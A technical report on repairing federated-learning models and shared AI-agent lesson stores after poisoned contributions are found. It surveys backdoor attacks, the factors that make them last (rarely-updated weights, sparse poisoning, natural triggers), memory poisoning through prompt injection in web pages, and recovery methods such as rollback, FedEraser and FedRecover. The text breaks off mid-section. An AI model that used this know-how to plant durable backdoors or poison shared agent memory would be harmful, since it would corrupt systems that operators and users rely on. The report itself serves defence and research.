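# Removing Poisoned Contributions After Discovery: Federated Models and Shared Agent Lessons

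## Pooled learning, poisoned contributions and what removal should achieve

Some machine-learning systems improve by pooling what many separate participants have learned. A phone maker can train one keyboard model on the typing of millions of users, and a company can have its software agents write down what worked so that other agents can read it. An operator may discover long afterward that one of the participants was malicious. By then the system has mixed that participant's contribution with everyone else's, so closing the account prevents new contributions but doesn't undo the effects of the earlier one. Researchers study how to repair these systems in two settings, one where the system stores what it has learned in a model's numerical weights and one where it stores it in a shared collection of text.

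### Learning pooled in model weights

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning". The Google researchers' motivating case was the phone, which holds photos and typed messages that would make good training data but that people want to keep private. In their scheme, each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data, which never leaves the device. The client sends back only a model update, which is the change that training made to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A central server combines the updates into one shared model, the global model.

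Training runs in rounds. One round of their algorithm, FederatedAveraging, goes as follows.

1. The server picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends each of them the current global model $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and makes several training passes over its own $n_k$ examples, nudging the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. It ends with its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$.
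3. The client returns that version or, equivalently, the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.
4. The server takes an average in which each client counts in proportion to its number of examples, with $n$ the total that the chosen clients hold between them:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their training moves a single weight, currently 2.00, by +0.20, +0.10 and −0.10. Weighting each change by the client's share of the examples gives a new value of 2.00 + 0.02 + 0.03 − 0.06 = 1.99, and every client chosen for the next round starts from 1.99. If the client with 100 examples later turns out to be malicious, its contribution to this round (+0.02) is easy to subtract. But honest clients computed their later updates from a starting point that the attacker had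 influenced, and subtraction cannot recover the updates they would have sent from a different starting point.

Federated training may take many rounds. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) put common image and word-prediction tasks at somewhat under 10,000 rounds, and note that clients keep updating a model as long as it is in use.

Privacy also shaped which records the server keeps. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store an update once the server had applied it, and noted that clients could send updates without identifying data. Later versions of federated learning added secure aggregation, a cryptographic procedure that lets the server learn the combined update without seeing any individual one. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe, this also prevents the server from tracing a bad update to the client that sent it. These measures are good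 for users, but they leave the server without records that would help repair the model later.

### Learning pooled in text

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and calls tools, such as a search engine or a payments system. Agents often start each session with no memory of earlier ones. The usual remedy is a lesson store, a shared collection of text items, called entries, that agents write and later retrieve. *Using agent memory*, the documentation for Anthropic's hosted agent service, describes a store that appears to the agent as a folder of up to 2,000 files. Whatever one session writes becomes visible to the other sessions that share the store. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, several agents can use one store with different access rights. For example, a company-wide store might be read-only while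 each user's own store accepts writes.

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) follows a lesson through a system that IBM has deployed in its own products. An agent filing an expense claim tried to submit it before converting the receipt from HEIC, an unsupported image format, and called the submission tool twice. Afterwards, a language model read the session record and wrote a guideline to convert unsupported receipts before submitting. When a different employee's claim came in with a TIFF receipt, the system retrieved that guideline, and the agent converted the file to PDF and submitted once.

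Lessons of this kind pile up and repeat one another, so a further step condenses them. In one of the IBM team's experiments, 147 practice sessions produced 290 lessons. The system grouped similar lessons and had a language model merge those that gave the same advice, which left 191 guidelines. Of these, 144 came from a single lesson each, and the other 47 combined the remaining 146 lessons. Anthropic runs a similar background job called "dreaming". According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the job takes an existing store and up to 100 past sessions and writes a new store with duplicates merged, contradicted entries replaced and new insights added, leaving the old store unchanged. Anthropic's announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), presents sharing lessons across agents as one of the attractions.

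A derived lesson is an entry, summary, rule or skill (a reusable procedure) written using earlier entries. The operator of a lesson store faces much the same problem with derived lessons as the server does with honest but contaminated updates. The process that wrote a derived lesson was honest, but it may have worked from bad material.

The two settings are similar enough that *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) treats the sharing of experience, skills and rules among agents as a federated problem. It notes that a single shared rule can end up in an agent's prompt, its memory, the expected effects of its tools, and the penalties that an automatic evaluator applies. If the rule is poisoned, each of those places needs cleaning. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) describes a repository for a population of agents in which the same agent can both produce and consume shared records. An agent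 can therefore read a bad record, act on it, and contribute the result.

### Poisoned contributions and backdoors

A poisoned contribution is an update or text entry that an attacker supplied or shaped to change the system's later behaviour. Some attackers want to make the model worse overall. Others plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the examples of an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird but handles other pictures normally, and a keyboard that completes certain sentences with a word the attacker picked.

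Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor completely. In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 clients, six of them malicious. The backdoored model classified 97.8% of ordinary digits correctly, the same as a model trained without the attackers. It also gave the attacker's label to 99.8% of the images that carried the trigger, a small white square in one corner. An operator who measured only accuracy on ordinary digits could not detect the backdoor or tell whether a repair had removed it.

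*MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on how agents form memories, includes a customer-support example in which an agent must decide whether two tickets are duplicates. The agent learns from a history that includes a true record of a successful merge where the account and order identifiers matched. The poisoned version of the history replaces the other authentic observations with fabricated records that support the attacker's preferred policy, which might be to merge similar-looking tickets without checking whose they are. The memory-building step then writes the bad lesson itself. The lesson has no effect until the system retrieves it for a task, so even a crude poisoned entry somewhat resembles a backdoor.

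An attacker can poison the store without write access to it. Anthropic warns that an agent processing untrusted material, such as a web page, may follow instructions planted there and write malicious content into the store, which later sessions then treat as trusted memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested this route on five memory systems with 155 multi-session task sequences. All five were susceptible, though the consequences varied considerably. During repair, the source of a poisoned entry may therefore turn out to be a document, and the agent named on the entry may be honest.

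### The goal of removal

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, offer the cleanest statement of what removal should achieve. After removal, an agent should behave like a twin that never saw the offending item. Let $R_T$ be the agent's state after $T$ steps and $z$ the item. Let $R_T^{-z}$ be the state that the same run would have reached with $z$ struck from its inputs and everything else left alone. A removal procedure $U$ is exact if

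$$U(R_T, z) = R_T^{-z}.$$

Because language models usually generate text with some randomness, a looser version of the definition allows the probabilities of future behaviour in the two cases to differ by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. Both versions require removing the item and everything that followed from it while keeping whatever the agent learned from other sources.

Their definition concerns one running agent, but it also applies fairly well to a lesson store, and work on federated learning uses nearly the same definition. Federated unlearning means removing the influence of one or more clients from a trained global model. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) defines the objective as a model that performs as closely as possible to one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data.

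Easy remedies tend to satisfy one part of the definition but not the other. Rollback restores a saved state from before the attack, which removes the poison but also every honest lesson learned since. Deleting only the bad entry keeps the honest lessons but leaves in place whatever the system derived from that entry.

Protecting "what honest contributors taught" means protecting honest data and honest experience, but it does not guarantee that every update or entry from an honest party survives. Suppose a support agent follows the poisoned ticket rule, gets no complaint from the customer, and records in good faith that the unverified merge went well. The agent is honest, but this record would not exist in the twin's world. Some honest updates and entries therefore have to be recomputed or dropped.

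Much of the unlearning literature assumes a cooperative client that asks to leave and wants its data forgotten. In *Federated Unlearning* (2022), the departing client begins the process by reversing its own training, which an attacker can't be relied on to do. The paper reports that its method needs 5 to 24 times less communication than retraining. Its criteria are still useful for judging the removal of poisoned contributions: efficacy (how completely the influence is gone), fidelity (how well the model still performs on the data it should retain) and efficiency (the resources used compared with retraining).

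### Why clean retraining is the standard, and why operators can seldom do it

Clean retraining means training again from the start without the malicious contributors. It is the standard because it meets the first half of the goal: the poisoned update never enters training, so nothing in the model can derive from it. The operator also doesn't need to know how the attack worked. Zhao and colleagues found that clean retraining reduced the success rate of the digit backdoor from 99.8% to 0.3%. An attack meant to degrade a model's overall performance had cut accuracy on a standard set of small photographs to 31.3%, and retraining raised it to 84.5%. The standard is slightly imprecise because training involves chance, so two clean retrainings yield somewhat different models. A repaired model only has to be as close to them as they are to each other.

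In that laboratory, a clean retraining of the digit model took 406 seconds, with all 14 honest clients available for all 200 rounds. In deployment, McMahan and colleagues expected phones to volunteer only when charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and each to join only a small number of rounds a day. Over a long training history, some clients also disappear for good. The server never had their data, so it cannot train in their place, and retraining without them loses what the model learned from that data. Clean retraining then fails the second half of the goal, and no one can build the model that removal should reproduce.

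After an attacker is expelled, some backdoors fade as honest training continues, but others last. The survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) reports that global models keep an advantage on the data of clients that have stopped taking part, and that this knowledge fades very slowly.

For agents, the counterpart of retraining is to rerun every session since the poisoning without the bad item. Yao and colleagues prove that this replay reproduces the twin exactly if the model's choices are deterministic or their randomness is fixed, all other inputs match what the twin would have received, and the agent has taken no irreversible action in the outside world since the item arrived. Production systems routinely break these conditions. Even on a simulated benchmark, with the randomness setting at zero and a fixed seed, Jayaram and colleagues saw about 32 of 168 tasks switch between success and failure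 from one identical run to the next. Outside a simulator, web pages change, users won't repeat old conversations, and the agent may already have taken irreversible actions, such as merging support tickets.

### Finding, tracing and undoing

Repair can be divided into three tasks that require different evidence. Finding the culprit means establishing that a client, agent or document was malicious. Tracing means determining what its contribution affected. Undoing means bringing the system as close as possible to the state it would be in if the contribution had never been made.

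In federated learning, tracing is nearly trivial because the whole global model depends on the attacker from the attacker's first round onwards, so the server only needs a record of who took part when. Undoing the attack is hard because there is no separate piece of the model to remove. In a lesson store, the operator can easily delete any entry, and the hard part is knowing which ones to delete. That depends on provenance, the record of who or what an entry came from and which entries it was made from. Anthropic keeps a log that lets a developer identify the agent and session a memory came from, which is enough to trace an entry written by one session. A rule condensed from a dozen entries needs a list of all of them, and such lists can easily lose information. For example, an early version of the IBM system's merging step silently dropped any provenance stored in a field that was not on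 a fixed list.

Removal requires a record of what influenced an agent. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the evidence that supports a conclusion from the things that influenced it, and notes that a false memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. A trail of citations will miss a poisoned entry that an agent read and acted on but never cited.

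In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that one successful path is enough to demonstrate an attack, but a claim of recovery has to cover the places where the attack's influence could become active again. They found little evidence so far on repairing descendants (entries derived directly or indirectly from the poisoned one) or on what happens once a repaired agent resumes learning.

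Work on removing poisoned contributions generally assumes that the culprits have already been identified. Zhao and colleagues assume that detection has caught the malicious clients, and Yao and colleagues start from a report that names the item and its source. Separating removal from detection is reasonable, but the list of culprits may be incomplete. If the detector in the digit experiment had caught only five of the six attackers, clean retraining on the remaining 15 clients would have included an attacker and might have rebuilt the backdoor. A method that exactly matched the retrained model with less computation would still have counted as a success. Expelling an honest client by mistake is also harmful, because it erases whatever only that client could teach the model. After finding a poisoned lesson, the operator of a lesson store can at least check what else came from the same session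 or document, if provenance records are available.

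## Why some backdoors fade when the attacker leaves and others last

After an operator expels an attacker, some backdoors disappear as honest clients continue training the global model, even if no one tries to remove them. Others still work many hundreds of rounds later. If a backdoor is fading quickly, the operator may only need to let training continue.

### How honest training erases a backdoor

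A backdoor fades only as far as honest training changes the weights that carry it. Averaging weakens a malicious update in the round in which the attacker submits it, because the server mixes it with honest updates. In later rounds, averaging doesn't dilute the backdoor further, because every honest client starts training from the poisoned global model. If no honest client changes a weight, the average change to that weight is zero and the attacker's value passes intact into the next round.

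A simplified case shows how much the speed can vary. Suppose the attacker has pushed one weight a distance $b_0$ away from the value that honest data favour, and that honest training removes a fixed fraction $r$ of the remaining distance in each round. (Training behaves roughly like this when a weight is close to its best value.) After $t$ rounds the remaining distance is

$$b_t = b_0\,(1-r)^t, \qquad\text{so it halves every}\qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-r)}\ \text{rounds.}$$

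If the distance shrinks by 5% a round, it halves in about 14 rounds and falls to 1% of its starting value in about 90. At 0.1% a round, the same declines take about 693 and 4,600 rounds. These rates are illustrative, but one model can easily contain both, because honest data strongly constrain some weights and barely constrain others.

The model's behaviour can stay the same while the weight shrinks. An image classifier gives the attacker's label whenever the push from the trigger outweighs the evidence in the rest of the picture. If that push starts out four times as strong as it needs to be, the trigger keeps working for about 27 rounds at the faster rate and about 1,386 at the slower one. Pictures differ in how much push they need, so the success rate usually falls gradually instead of all at once. Still, a backdoor whose success rate stays at 100% may be steadily weakening or not changing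 at all.

### Measuring a backdoor's lifespan

The usual measure is the lifespan, for which Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, give a precise definition. Let $t_0$ be the round in which the attacker finishes poisoning, $\theta_G^t$ the global model at round $t$, and $D_{\text{test}}$ a test set of inputs that carry the trigger. Let $f(\theta_G^t, D_{\text{test}})$ be the backdoor accuracy, the share of those inputs to which the model gives the attacker's answer. For a chosen threshold $\gamma$, the lifespan is

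$$L(\gamma) = \max\{\,t \mid f(\theta_G^t, D_{\text{test}}) > \gamma\,\} - t_0.$$

If the attacker stops at round 2,000 and backdoor accuracy last exceeds 50% at round 2,283, the 50% lifespan is 283 rounds.

The definition uses the last round above the threshold, which is safer than using the first round below it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw backdoor accuracy in their image models drop soon after the attack and then rise again, so an operator who stopped testing at the first dip would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone. The attacker had trained with small steps to stay close to the global model. Honest clients took larger steps, which at first moved the model away from the backdoor, but later training settled on a model that contained it.

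Lifespans from different papers are only roughly comparable, because they depend on the threshold used and on when counting starts. In one test on a small word-prediction model in *SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2025), the same backdoor lasted 107 rounds by a 50% threshold and 218 by a 3% threshold. The paper's formula counts from the start of the attack, but its discussion of the results counts from the end. In its main test on the small model, the count has to run from the end, because the attack ran for 100 rounds and the weakest backdoor had a lifespan of 36. If a backdoor is still above the threshold when the experiment finishes, only its minimum lifespan is known.

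### What the early experiments showed

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a single malicious client, chosen for a single round, could plant a backdoor in the global model. They tested an image classifier with 100 clients and a word predictor with about 83,000 clients, each a Reddit user. Backdoor accuracy reached almost 100% immediately, then declined over the next 95 rounds at a rate that depended on the trigger. A backdoor that made the classifier label cars in front of a striped wall as birds lasted longer than one that did the same for green cars. The team suspected that green cars looked more like the honest clients' own pictures, so honest training overwrote that backdoor sooner.

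The word predictor showed the same pattern. Backdoors with a common opening phrase faded faster, presumably because the phrase also appeared in honest users' posts. Even a poor one, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", worked for more than 20 rounds. About 94% of that model's weights were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. A client updates only the embeddings of words in its own text, so few clients change the embeddings for an opening phrase that few people type.

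The timing of the attack also mattered. In a 10,000-round run, backdoors inserted in the very early rounds soon vanished, while those inserted after round 1,000 tended to stay. Early in training, all clients learn the same common patterns, so their changes add up to a large update that overwrites whatever was there. Once the model is nearly trained, each client's changes mostly reflect quirks of its own data and largely cancel when the server averages them. In terms of the simplified case, $r$ shrinks as the model matures. Production models tend to be mature, so the result for later rounds is more relevant to operators.

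Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, explained the difference by which weights a backdoor depends on. Earlier work had found that a small number of weights account for most of the size of a combined honest update. Honest updates can erase a backdoor that depends on those weights in any round, but they are much less likely to erase one that depends on weights honest clients rarely change. The team tested this on a Reddit word predictor with 8,000 clients, 10 of them active in each round, and a server that capped the size of every update. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. A backdoor in rarely changed weights stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170.

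A test with random noise fits this explanation. When the server added a little noise to all the weights, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 13, and that of the backdoor in the quiet weights fell from 70 to 41. The noise changed weights that honest clients left alone, so it did more damage to the backdoor stored there. Zhang and colleagues also estimated how steeply the error on triggered inputs rose when the weights shifted slightly, and found that it rose less steeply for the longer-lived backdoor. Survival thus seems to depend on how far honest training moves the relevant weights and how much movement the backdoor can withstand.

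Dai and Li tested which of the honest clients' data erase a backdoor. They planted a backdoor that labelled cars in front of striped walls as birds, then removed one kind of picture at a time from the honest clients' data and continued training. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed the other cars and faded sooner when they removed the birds. Removing any other kind of picture made very little difference.

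Ordinary cars look much like the triggered ones but carry the correct label, so training on them weakens the backdoor. Birds carry the label the attacker wanted, so training on them helps preserve the false association. This agrees with the guess about green cars, and it means that how fast a backdoor fades depends on which clients are still training. If most clients with pictures of cars drop out, a backdoor involving cars will probably last longer.

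### Longer lifespans in later work

Most of the numbers since then come from researchers who designed attacks to last and compared them with older attacks. In the table, "ordinary" means a backdoor planted without measures to make it last, and "longest" means the one that lasted longest in the same comparison. The rows differ in task, threshold and length of attack, so the numbers are best compared within a row.

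| Measured by | Model and task | Threshold | Ordinary (rounds) | Longest (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | small word predictor (LSTM) | 50% | 11 | 67 |
| Choe and colleagues | small word predictor (LSTM) | 3% | 36 | 166 |
| Dai and Li | image classifier, 100 classes | 50% | 133 | 661 |
| Choe and colleagues | larger word predictor (GPT-2) | 50% | 355 | 565 |

The ordinary backdoor in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, lasted longer than the most durable one in the small word predictor, which has 10 million. Choe and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's size, which makes honest updates less likely to overwrite any given weight. Size can't be the only factor, though, because when Dai and Li moved from an 18-layer image network to a 34-layer one, the lifespan of an ordinary backdoor, this time measured at a 40% threshold, dropped from 215 rounds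 to 13.

The trigger also continued to affect how long a backdoor lasted. The most durable version of the striped-wall backdoor lasted 1,106 rounds, compared with 264 for a backdoor triggered by racing stripes, whose colour and position vary more from car to car. An operator who knows only the type of model therefore has very little basis for predicting how long a backdoor will last.

The server's settings can also preserve a backdoor. FedProx is a variant of federated averaging that penalises clients for moving far from the global model, which steadies training when their data differ. Dai and Li found that it raised the lifespan of one of their image backdoors, triggered by bicycles against a black background, from 661 rounds to 1,522. This may be because the penalty that keeps honest clients near the current model also keeps them near its backdoor. Adding noise cut the same backdoor's lifespan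 from 661 rounds to 150.

*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes another long-lasting backdoor attack, called EDBA. The team trained a classifier for small photographs on clients with unevenly distributed data, while the server ran a defence that groups similar updates, limits their size and adds noise. Malicious clients took part for the first 400 rounds, then the team removed them and honest clients continued training alone.

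Two older backdoors gradually declined, but the EDBA backdoor stayed highly effective for more than 1,000 rounds, and the model did not return to a clean state. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the backdoor and the ordinary task in the model, which meant that honest updates did little to disrupt the backdoor. They show the result as a curve for one dataset and give no final percentage, so it is good evidence that a backdoor can last that long but weak evidence of how often one would.

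*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that flags crimes and other anomalies in surveillance video. Four clients, representing four agencies, held 1,520 videos in total, trained on 80% of them and took part in every round. The client with the most data was malicious and taught the model to treat anomalies in low light as normal. Its attack began at round 50 of 1,000. The study compared a continuous attack with a sparse one, in which the client poisoned its updates only intermittently, and averaged five runs of each configuration.

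At its peak, the continuous attack hid an average of 77.1% of low-light anomalies, compared with 56.7% for the sparse attack. In the configuration the authors highlight, however, the continuous attack faded faster. It took 53 rounds to settle below 25%, while the sparse attack took 250.

This contrast comes from one of five settings for the share of the model's weights that the attacker altered, and it doesn't hold in all of them. The sparse attack lasted clearly longer than the continuous one in two settings, shorter in two and about as long in one. It averaged 120 rounds against 82 for the continuous attack, but under FedProx the order reversed, with 119 for sparse and 136 for continuous. The paper's two measures of durability are also hard to reconcile. For the case that settled below 25% after 250 rounds, a separate count gives 382 rounds above 25%, which is impossible if both figures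 describe the same curve. Averaging over runs or over a window of rounds could produce the mismatch. Slow poisoning may well leave a longer-lasting backdoor, but these results don't establish it.

It is also unclear whether every backdoor eventually fades. Dai and Li write that honest training will inevitably erase any backdoor in the long run, however strong the attacker. Kaur and colleagues report that their most persistent backdoor never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds after the attack, and conclude that honest training alone is not enough. Both could be right, since a weight that lost 0.1% of its displacement each round would still hold about 40% of it after 919 rounds.

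Part of that remaining 20% may not be due to the backdoor. Any video model will miss some anomalies in the dark, and the paper's tables give no miss rate for an unattacked model. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because an operator can seldom wait thousands of rounds to see whether a backdoor fades.

### When waiting is a defensible remedy

Waiting for a backdoor to fade makes sense only if every attacker has been removed. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that someone who controls fewer than 1% of the clients can keep a backdoor in place indefinitely without lowering the model's accuracy on its main task. A single attacker the operator has missed may therefore be enough to restore the backdoor as honest training erases it.

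Waiting for a backdoor to fade also requires the remaining honest clients to train on data that work against it, and the harm in the meantime has to be bearable. A few weeks of fading might be acceptable for a keyboard that occasionally suggests a brand name. If a surveillance model overlooks assaults in the dark, the operator would have to take it out of service or have people review the footage while it recovers. At one training round an hour, the 11 rounds Zhang and colleagues measured for an ordinary backdoor would pass in half a day, while 1,000 rounds would take six weeks. At one round a day, 1,000 rounds would take almost three years.

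If the operator knows the trigger, it can check whether waiting is working by testing the global model every few rounds on inputs that carry the trigger. A few examples can be enough to build the test set. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested each image backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs. The operator would also test a model saved before the attack, to get the ordinary error rate on the same inputs. Testing should continue well past the first drop, in case backdoor accuracy recovers. An operator could also set a deadline in advance, though the table shows how hard it is to choose one. Fifty rounds without any decline would be a bad sign in a small word predictor but would be almost meaningless in GPT-2.

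The operator will often know that a client was malicious without knowing what its backdoor does. Ordinary accuracy is no more help here than it was with the digit classifier. The sparse attack on the video model lowered accuracy by only 1.66%, which is within its usual 2–3% variation between rounds.

Some methods try to work out the trigger from the model itself. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that Neural Cleanse, one of the best known, works only on pixel patterns in image classifiers with a limited number of classes, and that an attacker who expects such a defence can evade it. Neural Cleanse would miss naturally occurring triggers, such as a green car, a phrase or a dark street.

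An operator could look for natural triggers by sorting its test data by condition (lighting, location, crowding, topic) and checking whether the current model does much worse than the saved one under any of them. This should catch the kind of backdoor Kaur and colleagues built, if the operator thinks of the right condition and has enough examples of it. It would miss a trigger that only the attacker produces.

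If the server kept the attacker's individual updates, it could also measure how far honest training has since moved the weights those updates changed most. This would show whether the conditions for fading exist, but not whether the backdoor is gone, because some image models moved away from a backdoor and then returned to it. A server that uses secure aggregation can't make this measurement because it doesn't have the individual updates.

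When the trigger is unknown, the operator may have reasons to hope that a backdoor is fading but cannot reliably confirm it. Because some backdoors last for hundreds of rounds, waiting is better treated as an interim measure while the operator prepares to actively remove the attacker's influence.

### Training that has stopped removes nothing

Backdoors fade only while the model keeps training, so a long period without attacks is reassuring only if training continued during it. Once training ends, the weights stop changing, $r$ is zero, and a backdoor in the final model does not fade. Copies already installed on devices also keep the backdoor until an updated model replaces them, even if the server's version has since recovered.

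A nearly finished model can come close to the same condition before training ends. Clients still send updates, but most of them cancel out, so the weights barely move. Counting the rounds since the attacker left would then overstate how far the backdoor has faded. The combined change to the weights in each round is a better guide, and the server can compute it even under secure aggregation.

After training has stopped, an operator can resume it with clients it trusts. Zhang and colleagues note that a few more passes of training erased the backdoors of earlier attacks. Resuming takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, and is worth trying when the trigger is known and the operator can monitor the result. It may do little against a backdoor in weights that honest data barely change, and the operator then has to replay the training without the attacker or edit the finished model.

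## Replaying federated training without the malicious clients

If the server kept training records, an operator can rerun the training without the malicious clients and reuse parts of the old run, so that honest clients don't have to repeat all their work. The main difficulty is that the honest clients' records from the old run also reflect the attack's effects.

### Why subtracting the attacker's updates fails

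The server can't undo an attack by subtracting the attacker's stored updates. Suppose a model is a single number that starts at 0, the best value for the honest client's data. The attacker moves it to 4, and the honest client then trains on its own data and pulls it back to 2. Subtracting the attacker's update of 4 gives −2. Retraining without the attacker gives 0, because the honest client starts at its best value and has nothing to correct.

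The honest client's update of −2 was a response to the attack, and it stays in the model when the server subtracts only the attacker's update. The error grows as honest training continues. Once the honest client has brought the number back to 0, its updates total −4, so subtracting the attacker's 4 would move a fully recovered model to −4. Starting again from 0 and adding only the honest client's stored updates gives the same wrong answers.

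Liu, Ma and colleagues called this problem "forward coupling" in *Federated Unlearning* (2020), one of several papers with that title. They removed one of 20 clients and rebuilt the model by adding up the other clients' stored updates unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, this took 0.13 seconds, while clean retraining took about 50 minutes. But the rebuilt model classified only 40.8% of test photographs correctly, while the retrained one classified roughly 57% correctly.

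That experiment removed a single ordinary client. In *FedRecover*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried the same shortcut after 20% of the clients had attacked in every round, and the rebuilt models did little better than random guessing. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) got similar results on handwritten digits, with error rates of 85% to 90%, compared with 90% for guessing. The backdoor's success rate in those models was zero, so an operator who tested only for the backdoor would have thought the repair had worked completely.

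Subtraction remains attractive because it needs little storage and computation. *FedTrident* (2026), a defence for road-condition classifiers, stores one running total per client instead of every update, and subtracts the attacker's total from the global model. Its derivation includes a correction for later rounds' dependence on earlier ones. But a running total doesn't record which model each honest update started from, so the server can't use it to work out how honest clients would have trained without the attacker.

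The survey *Federated Unlearning* describes another variant, FAST, which subtracts the malicious clients' contributions one round at a time for as long as the model keeps improving. In the one-number example, this rule would stop at the right value if the steps were small enough, after removing 2 of the attacker's 4. But the rule depends on a measure of performance, and ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal a backdoor.

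### Rolling back to a checkpoint

Rolling back to a checkpoint saved before the attack discards the contaminated updates. If an attacker first took part in round 300 of 2,000, the model saved after round 299 is clean, but the honest clients have to repeat 1,701 rounds.

Attackers usually first take part early in training. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 10 at random each round, there is about a 90% chance that the first round includes at least one attacker. Rolling back to before that round is the same as retraining from scratch without the attackers. Cao and colleagues add that the server doesn't know in which round the attack began, so it may not be able to choose a later checkpoint with confidence.

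*SIFU* (2022) lets the server restart from a later round by tolerating a small amount of the removed client's influence. The server calculates an upper limit on how much each client could have affected the model by each round. It restarts from a round where the removed client's limit is low enough, adds random noise to mask the remaining influence, and trains again. To remove a second client later, it must recalculate the limits, because the current model comes from a restarted run.

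*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) uses rollback automatically during training. Its experiments found that a severe attack could leave a model unable to regain its accuracy even after several rounds without attacks, so waiting was not enough. The server therefore estimates the model's loss $e_t$ (its average error) in each round from figures that clients report. It discards the round and returns to the last approved checkpoint if

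$$e_t > \gamma\, e_{t-1},$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold set in advance. This limits the loss of honest work to about one round, but it only catches sudden damage. With $\gamma = 1.1$, an attacker who raised the loss by 5% a round could raise it by 63% in ten rounds without triggering a rollback. A backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged wouldn't trigger one at all.

### FedEraser: old sizes, new directions

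The first two replay methods restart from a clean model and repeat the training, using stored history to reduce the work. Liu and colleagues introduced the earlier one, FedEraser, in a 2020 paper. During normal training, the server saves every client's update once every $\Delta t$ rounds. To remove a client, it returns to the initial model and repeats the following steps for each saved round $t_j$.

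1. The server sends the current rebuilt model to the remaining clients.
2. Each remaining client $k$ trains on its own data for a shorter time than usual and returns a fresh update $\hat U_k^{t_j}$.
3. The server keeps the direction of the fresh update but gives it the length of the stored one, $U_k^{t_j}$:

$$\tilde U_k^{t_j} = \lVert U_k^{t_j}\rVert\,\frac{\hat U_k^{t_j}}{\lVert \hat U_k^{t_j}\rVert}$$

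4. The server averages these adjusted updates and adds the result to the rebuilt model.

Suppose a client's stored update changed two weights by +0.3 and −0.4, a length of 0.5. The client trains briefly on the rebuilt model and produces a fresh update of +0.06 and +0.08, a length of 0.1. The server multiplies the fresh update by five to match the stored length, giving +0.3 and +0.4. The second weight moves in the opposite direction from the original run. The first saved round needs no adjustment because every client started it from the initial model, which the removed client had not influenced.

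Replay is faster than retraining because the server replays only one of every $\Delta t$ rounds, and clients do only a fraction $r$ of their usual local training in each. The expected speed-up is therefore $\Delta t / r$. With $\Delta t = 2$ and $r = 0.5$, the expected speed-up is fourfold, and the measured speed-ups on four datasets ranged from 3.4 to 4.8. The replayed model's test accuracy was on average 0.61% away from that of a cleanly retrained model. The mean angle between the two models' last-layer weights was 4.0°, compared with 10.6° when the server added up unadjusted updates.

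FedEraser ran faster when it saved fewer rounds, but it seemed to remove less of the client's influence. When it saved every tenth round instead of every round, the rebuilt digit model was 2.3% more accurate on the removed client's data, which Liu and colleagues interpreted as a sign of leftover influence. Accuracy on ordinary test data also rose, by 1.2%, so only part of the 2.3% increase can be a sign of that influence. All these tests removed an ordinary client, so they show little about how well FedEraser removes backdoors.

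The adjustment also corrects only the direction of a stored update, and its length can also reflect the attacker's influence. In the one-number example, the honest client's stored update has a length of 2 only because it was undoing the attack. If the rebuilt model were at 0.1, the fresh update would correctly point down towards 0, but a step of length 2 would take the model to −1.9. The example is extreme, since a real honest client mostly learns from its data and only partly reacts to an attacker. Still, stored lengths become less reliable as the original attack gets stronger.

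### FedRecover: estimating what honest clients would have sent

Cao and colleagues designed FedRecover specifically for poisoning. It replaces more of the clients' work by having the server estimate most of the honest updates itself. Here an update is the gradient, the slope of the client's error at the current weights. The server moves the weights in the opposite direction by an amount set by the learning rate $\eta$.

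Let $\bar w_t$ be the original global model in round $t$ and $\bar g_t^i$ the update that client $i$ sent then. Let $\hat w_t$ be the recovered model in the same round of the replay. The update that client $i$ would send now is

$$g_t^i = \bar g_t^i + H_t^i\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t).$$

The matrix $H_t^i$ describes the curvature of the client's error, which is how quickly the error's slope changes as each weight moves. The formula corrects the old update for the difference between the old model and the recovered one.

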